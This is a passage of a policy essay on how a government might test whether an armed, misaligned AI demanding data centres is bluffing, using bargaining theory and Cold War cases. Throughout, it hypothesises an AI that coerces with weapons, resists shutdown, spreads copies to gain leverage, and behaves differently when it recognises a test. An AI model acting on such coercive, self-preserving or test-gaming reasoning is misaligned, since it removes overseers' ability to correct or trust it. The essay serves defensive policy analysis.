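The copy used for testing has to match the AI making the demands. Two systems built on the same model can behave differently if they have different instructions, memories or tools, and the armed AI may have changed since the developer last saved it. The engineers should also work on isolated machines, or the armed AI may discover what the government is testing.

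A bigger problem is that the copy may recognise that it is being tested. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that current models can often tell when they are in a test and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A copy might behave gently because its training rewarded gentleness in tests. It might also guess what the test is for and, if it shares the armed AI's goals, could punish every slight to make the armed AI look resolute. Because its weapons are imaginary, it would lose nothing by doing so.

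A real late delivery, unlike a staged scenario, keeps its stakes even if the armed AI realises at once that the government is testing it. The building is still late, and punishing the delay still uses up something the AI might want later. Recognising the test mainly gives the AI a reason to think about its reputation.

Simulations are therefore better evidence that a probe is dangerous than that it is safe. If copies fire their weapons in response to a six-hour delay in even a few of a thousand runs, the government should be very reluctant to try a real delay, although some of those copies may have been pretending. If no copy fires, the government has only a weak reason to think that the armed AI wouldn't fire either.

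### Five premises behind a real probe

The case for going on to defy the AI in reality depends on five premises:

1. Some defiance is small enough that even a resolute AI would not carry out its threat in full.
2. A resolute AI would react to it differently from a bluffing one.
3. The AI's reaction to small defiance predicts its reaction to large defiance.
4. The government can observe the reaction and interpret it in time.
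5. The probe teaches the government more than it teaches the AI.

If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is one of the best sources for judging how a government could test an AI's threat. He applies bargaining theory, which political scientists developed to explain wars between states, to AIs that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out much stronger AIs because they would lose so little by fighting that the theory would no longer apply. Advice about testing an AI's resolve doesn't apply to those AIs either.

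The AI's own interests are the best reason to expect it to show restraint over small acts of defiance. If it fired all its weapons because a building was finished late, it would lose the threat that made the government obey and leave the government little reason not to destroy it. An AI that wants to survive and keep bargaining should therefore prefer a smaller punishment. This argument is weaker if the AI has copies elsewhere that would survive retaliation, and it fails if the weapons fire automatically.

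The AI and the government may also disagree about what counts as a small act of defiance. Goldstein, following Schelling, argues that people keep wars limited by stopping at conspicuous lines, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. Humans and AIs may share few of these lines, partly because an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own. In Goldstein's example game, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Similarly, if a government tests the AI by delivering something late, the AI has to believe that the government isn't planning any larger defiance.

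Whether resolute and bluffing AIs react differently to a test depends on how much the AI loses by punishing. If it can cut a power line and lose almost nothing, both types will probably cut it and the government will learn very little. An AI that is good at modelling people can make the test even less informative by working out which reaction officials would take for resolve. Goldstein thinks bluffing may have an unusually large effect in such a conflict, because people are so uncertain about what AIs can do. A bluffer would find it harder to imitate a reaction that requires the weapons themselves, such as moving a missile, but few governments would want to provoke such a reaction.

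**A link between small and large defiance.** This looks like the weakest premise. One model in Payne's simulated crises kept closely to its signals at low stakes but often exceeded them once the crisis turned nuclear. Goldstein notes more generally that AI systems can behave surprisingly in situations unlike those they were tested in. An AI that wants to survive may also fight much harder over a shutdown than over a building. By the ninth demand, it would also have eight more data centres than when the government tested it.

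An AI that acts through many copies of itself could be somewhat more predictable than an army, whose commanders have different temperaments. If the same model controls every weapon, one copy's restraint is some evidence that the others will also show restraint. But the copies can also all make the same mistake at once.

**Observing the reaction in time.** The officials in Berlin had hours to find someone to talk to. Goldstein suggests that AIs may make decisions in nanoseconds, so the AI could finish reacting before a minister heard that the probe had begun. The government might also miss the reaction entirely. Rendall and colleagues describe how a superintelligent AI could spread copies of itself through the internet or hack into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. A government that was watching only its power lines could fail to detect either action.

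Interpretation would be difficult even with good monitoring. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) mentions a 257-page index of statements and responses that analysts of Russia's nuclear threats can consult. Nobody could have compiled one for an AI making its first demand. The speed of the AI's decisions matters less when it wants something that people can only deliver slowly, such as a building that takes three days to hand over.

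**Learning more than the AI does.** An AI that models people well may already predict the government accurately, so it would learn little from a probe. The government starts out knowing far less about the AI, so it has more to learn. The premise that the government learns more than the coercer is therefore more plausible for an AI than for many human coercers. But the AI can still learn from a probe how much punishment makes this particular government obey. If copies of the AI are threatening several governments, they can all use that information immediately, so those governments should share their own results just as quickly.

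### Reducing the possible damage first

A government should protect itself before it tests the threat. In the worked example, testing is better than complying only if the loss would be less than about 153 if the AI carried out its threat in full. A government that faces a larger loss should first try to reduce it by moving people away from likely targets, supplying hospitals with generators and separating important networks from any the AI can reach.

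Some protective measures could provoke an attack. Goldstein explains that a party that expects to lose power has a reason to fight before that happens. If engineers disable the AI's launchers one at a time, the AI has a reason to use the remaining ones and time to do so. A government should start with measures that protect people without taking anything from the AI. Such measures also weaken the threat, but they don't force the AI to choose between using its weapons and losing them.

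The human cases suggest that a government should not test a threat at all in any of these situations:

- Full execution would be catastrophic, the government can't reduce the harm, and it could survive complying.
- The threat may be automatic, and nobody knows what triggers it.
- No reaction would change what the government does next.
- The smallest available probe looks like the start of an attack.

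The AI's threat against a shutdown probably belongs on this list, because even a small power cut could make each side more afraid that the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues also see this mutual fear as a danger between humans and AI. If the government decides it has to switch the AI off, it should prepare to do so completely instead of rehearsing on the real system.

### Four probes in order of risk

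The demand for data centres is easier to test because the government can defy it slightly without threatening the AI's existence. The order and stopping rules proposed here are inferences from the human cases, and nobody has tried them on an AI.

Before each probe, officials should write down how they expect a resolute AI and a bluffing one to react, how long they will wait and what will make them stop. Two teams should interpret the result separately, as the nuclear assessors do. One official should have the authority to end the probe without calling a meeting. Similarly, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026) lets NEST's director depart from procedure at once to save lives, but requires the director to explain why in writing within 24 hours.

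The government could **ask for clarification or time**. For example, it could ask whether "the data centre" includes the backup generators, or whether it could hand over the building at six in the evening instead of noon. This isn't defiance, because the deadline hasn't passed. A precise answer from the AI shows what it would treat as defiance. If the AI grants the six hours, it probably cares more about getting the building than about punctuality. That could be true of a resolute AI or a bluffer, so the government should hardly change its estimate of the AI's resolve. If the AI punishes the question, it doesn't share the government's idea of a small matter, and the government shouldn't go any further. The main drawback of asking is that the AI may close a loophole the government could have used.

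The government could test the threat by handing over the first data centre six hours late. It announces the delay without asking permission or making up an excuse, and keeps the keys, passwords and staff ready so that it can hand over the building within minutes. If the AI cuts the power for six hours in return, it has shown that it can punish in proportion. This supports the premise that small defiance brings small punishment, though a bluffing AI might have done the same. If nothing happens, the AI may be bluffing, patient or busy with something the government can't see. The next building is due in three days, so the government may have to deliver that one on time before it can work out why the AI didn't respond.

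**The government could withhold one separable item.** It hands over the second building but keeps a storeroom of spare parts. It lists the missing parts in the handover papers, so the AI can't overlook them, and offers to deliver them within an hour of a request. A request would show that the AI checks what it receives and will sometimes ask before it punishes. If the AI ignores the shortfall, it can probably manage without spare parts for now, but the government learns little about whether it would tolerate losing a building. If the AI responds with a new and larger demand, it may be using shortfalls as pretexts. The government should then deliver the parts and stop testing.

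**The government could openly refuse a minor demand.** If the AI also wants a daily report on the movements of twelve engineers, the government could tell it privately that it will keep handing over buildings but won't send the reports. The AI can't mistake this for an accident or a delay, so its reaction is more informative than its reactions to the milder probes. The government will also find it harder to back down without showing that punishment works. If the AI lets the refusal stand, the government learns that it can refuse to send reports, but not whether it can refuse to hand over a data centre.

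| Probe | Stop and comply if | Human case behind the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification or time | The AI punishes the question or shortens the deadline | The Soviet note of November 1958, whose vague deadline gave both sides room to talk |
| Deliver late | The AI hurts anyone, or the announced six hours are up | The three trucks held at Babelsberg in 1958, which the Soviets released the same evening |
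| Withhold one item | The AI punishes the shortfall or adds a new demand | Iran's first breach in 2019, which was about 1% over the limit and open to inspection |
| Refuse a minor demand | The punishment exceeds the limit officials set beforehand | Lightner's refusal to show his papers in 1961, which led to a standoff between tanks |

At every stage, the government should also stop the test if the AI starts copying itself elsewhere or preparing its weapons. Either could mean that it has mistaken the probe for an attack.

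When an AI lets four probes pass, that is weaker evidence of a bluff than it seems. Suppose the government starts with a 40% estimate that the AI is resolute, and a bluffer is twice as likely as a resolute AI to let each probe pass. If the four reactions were independent, they would lower the estimate to 4%. But a resolute AI may have a policy of ignoring anything less than a missing building. If that policy explains all four reactions, they count as one observation, and the estimate falls only to 25%.

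### If the AI punishes every probe

Governments are publicly known to probe threats, so an AI could prepare by committing itself to punish every shortfall in compliance, however small. A bluffing AI and a resolute one would then react the same way, and the government would suffer the punishment without learning which it faced.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how advanced AIs might make such commitments. Each AI adopts a "program", a procedure that determines what it will demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. In one example, an AI demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if the two sides can't agree. An armed AI could similarly insist on perfect punctuality from any government it expected to back down. DiGiovanni adds that an agent might cut itself off from information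 so that its opponent can't influence it by committing first.

His model concerns two AIs and assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. A government runs a probe because neither assumption holds in its own situation. If officials can't verify that the AI has bound itself, its claim to have done so may be a bluff, like any other threat.

Such a commitment would also have a downside for the AI if it intended to carry out its full threat. If each of the ten deliveries has a one-in-ten chance of an honest delay, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be late, and the AI would then have to use its weapons on a government that was trying to obey. An AI that wants the buildings therefore has good reason to keep some discretion over how it responds to a late delivery.

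A commitment to punish every shortfall mildly is more plausible, because the AI could keep it without giving up too much. The government should then stop making small probes, since each would bring more punishment and no information. It would have to use the evidence it already had to decide whether to comply or refuse. The objection is therefore a good reason to stop after the first uninformative result, but not to rule out every probe in advance. It is much stronger if the AI doesn't care whether it gets the buildings.

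### If both sides would prefer a settlement

A probe might also wreck an agreement that would have left both sides better off. In Goldstein's version of the bargaining model, two parties divide a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys part of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If war would destroy 20% and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Both should therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4.

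They may still fight if they disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. People find AI capabilities hard to measure, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and many humans may assume that an AI can only be docile. A probe could help by correcting a government's false belief that the AI was powerless, but it could also convince the AI that the government never keeps its word.

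Better information doesn't help if the two sides can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein's main worry is that AIs will keep growing stronger and then demand better terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two sides divide a new pot every year for five years, and that a war in the first year would destroy a fifth of all five pots and give the winner the rest. The AI's chance of winning is 50% now but will be 80% from the second year, once it has the data centres. If the government fights now, it can expect 5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2. If it makes peace, the AI can later limit it to what it could expect from a war it has a 20% chance of winning, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 a year. Even if the AI gave up the whole of the first pot, the government would receive only 1 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.64. The AI therefore can't concede enough in the first year to make peace better for the government than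 war, and testing the AI's threat wouldn't change that.

The demand for data centres creates this problem because each one makes the AI stronger. Goldstein compares such bargains to disputes over the Golan Heights, where control of the high ground brought a military advantage. He puts an AI's off-switch in the same category, since accepting one makes the AI less powerful. If the AI demands something that shifts power in this way, there may be no stable settlement that a probe could disrupt.

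The objection is more serious when the AI wants something that wouldn't make it much stronger, such as legal protection against deletion. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that existing legal institutions are unprepared for strategic competition between humans and misaligned AIs. Goldstein suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions and capping increases in their capabilities. Both proposals would be hard to negotiate under threat, but a government that might obtain such terms should explore them before it tests the threat.

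Once the two sides have an agreement, a late delivery breaches it, and the AI would have reason to treat it as a breach. A government that wants to keep checking the AI's intentions after that should negotiate inspections into the agreement.
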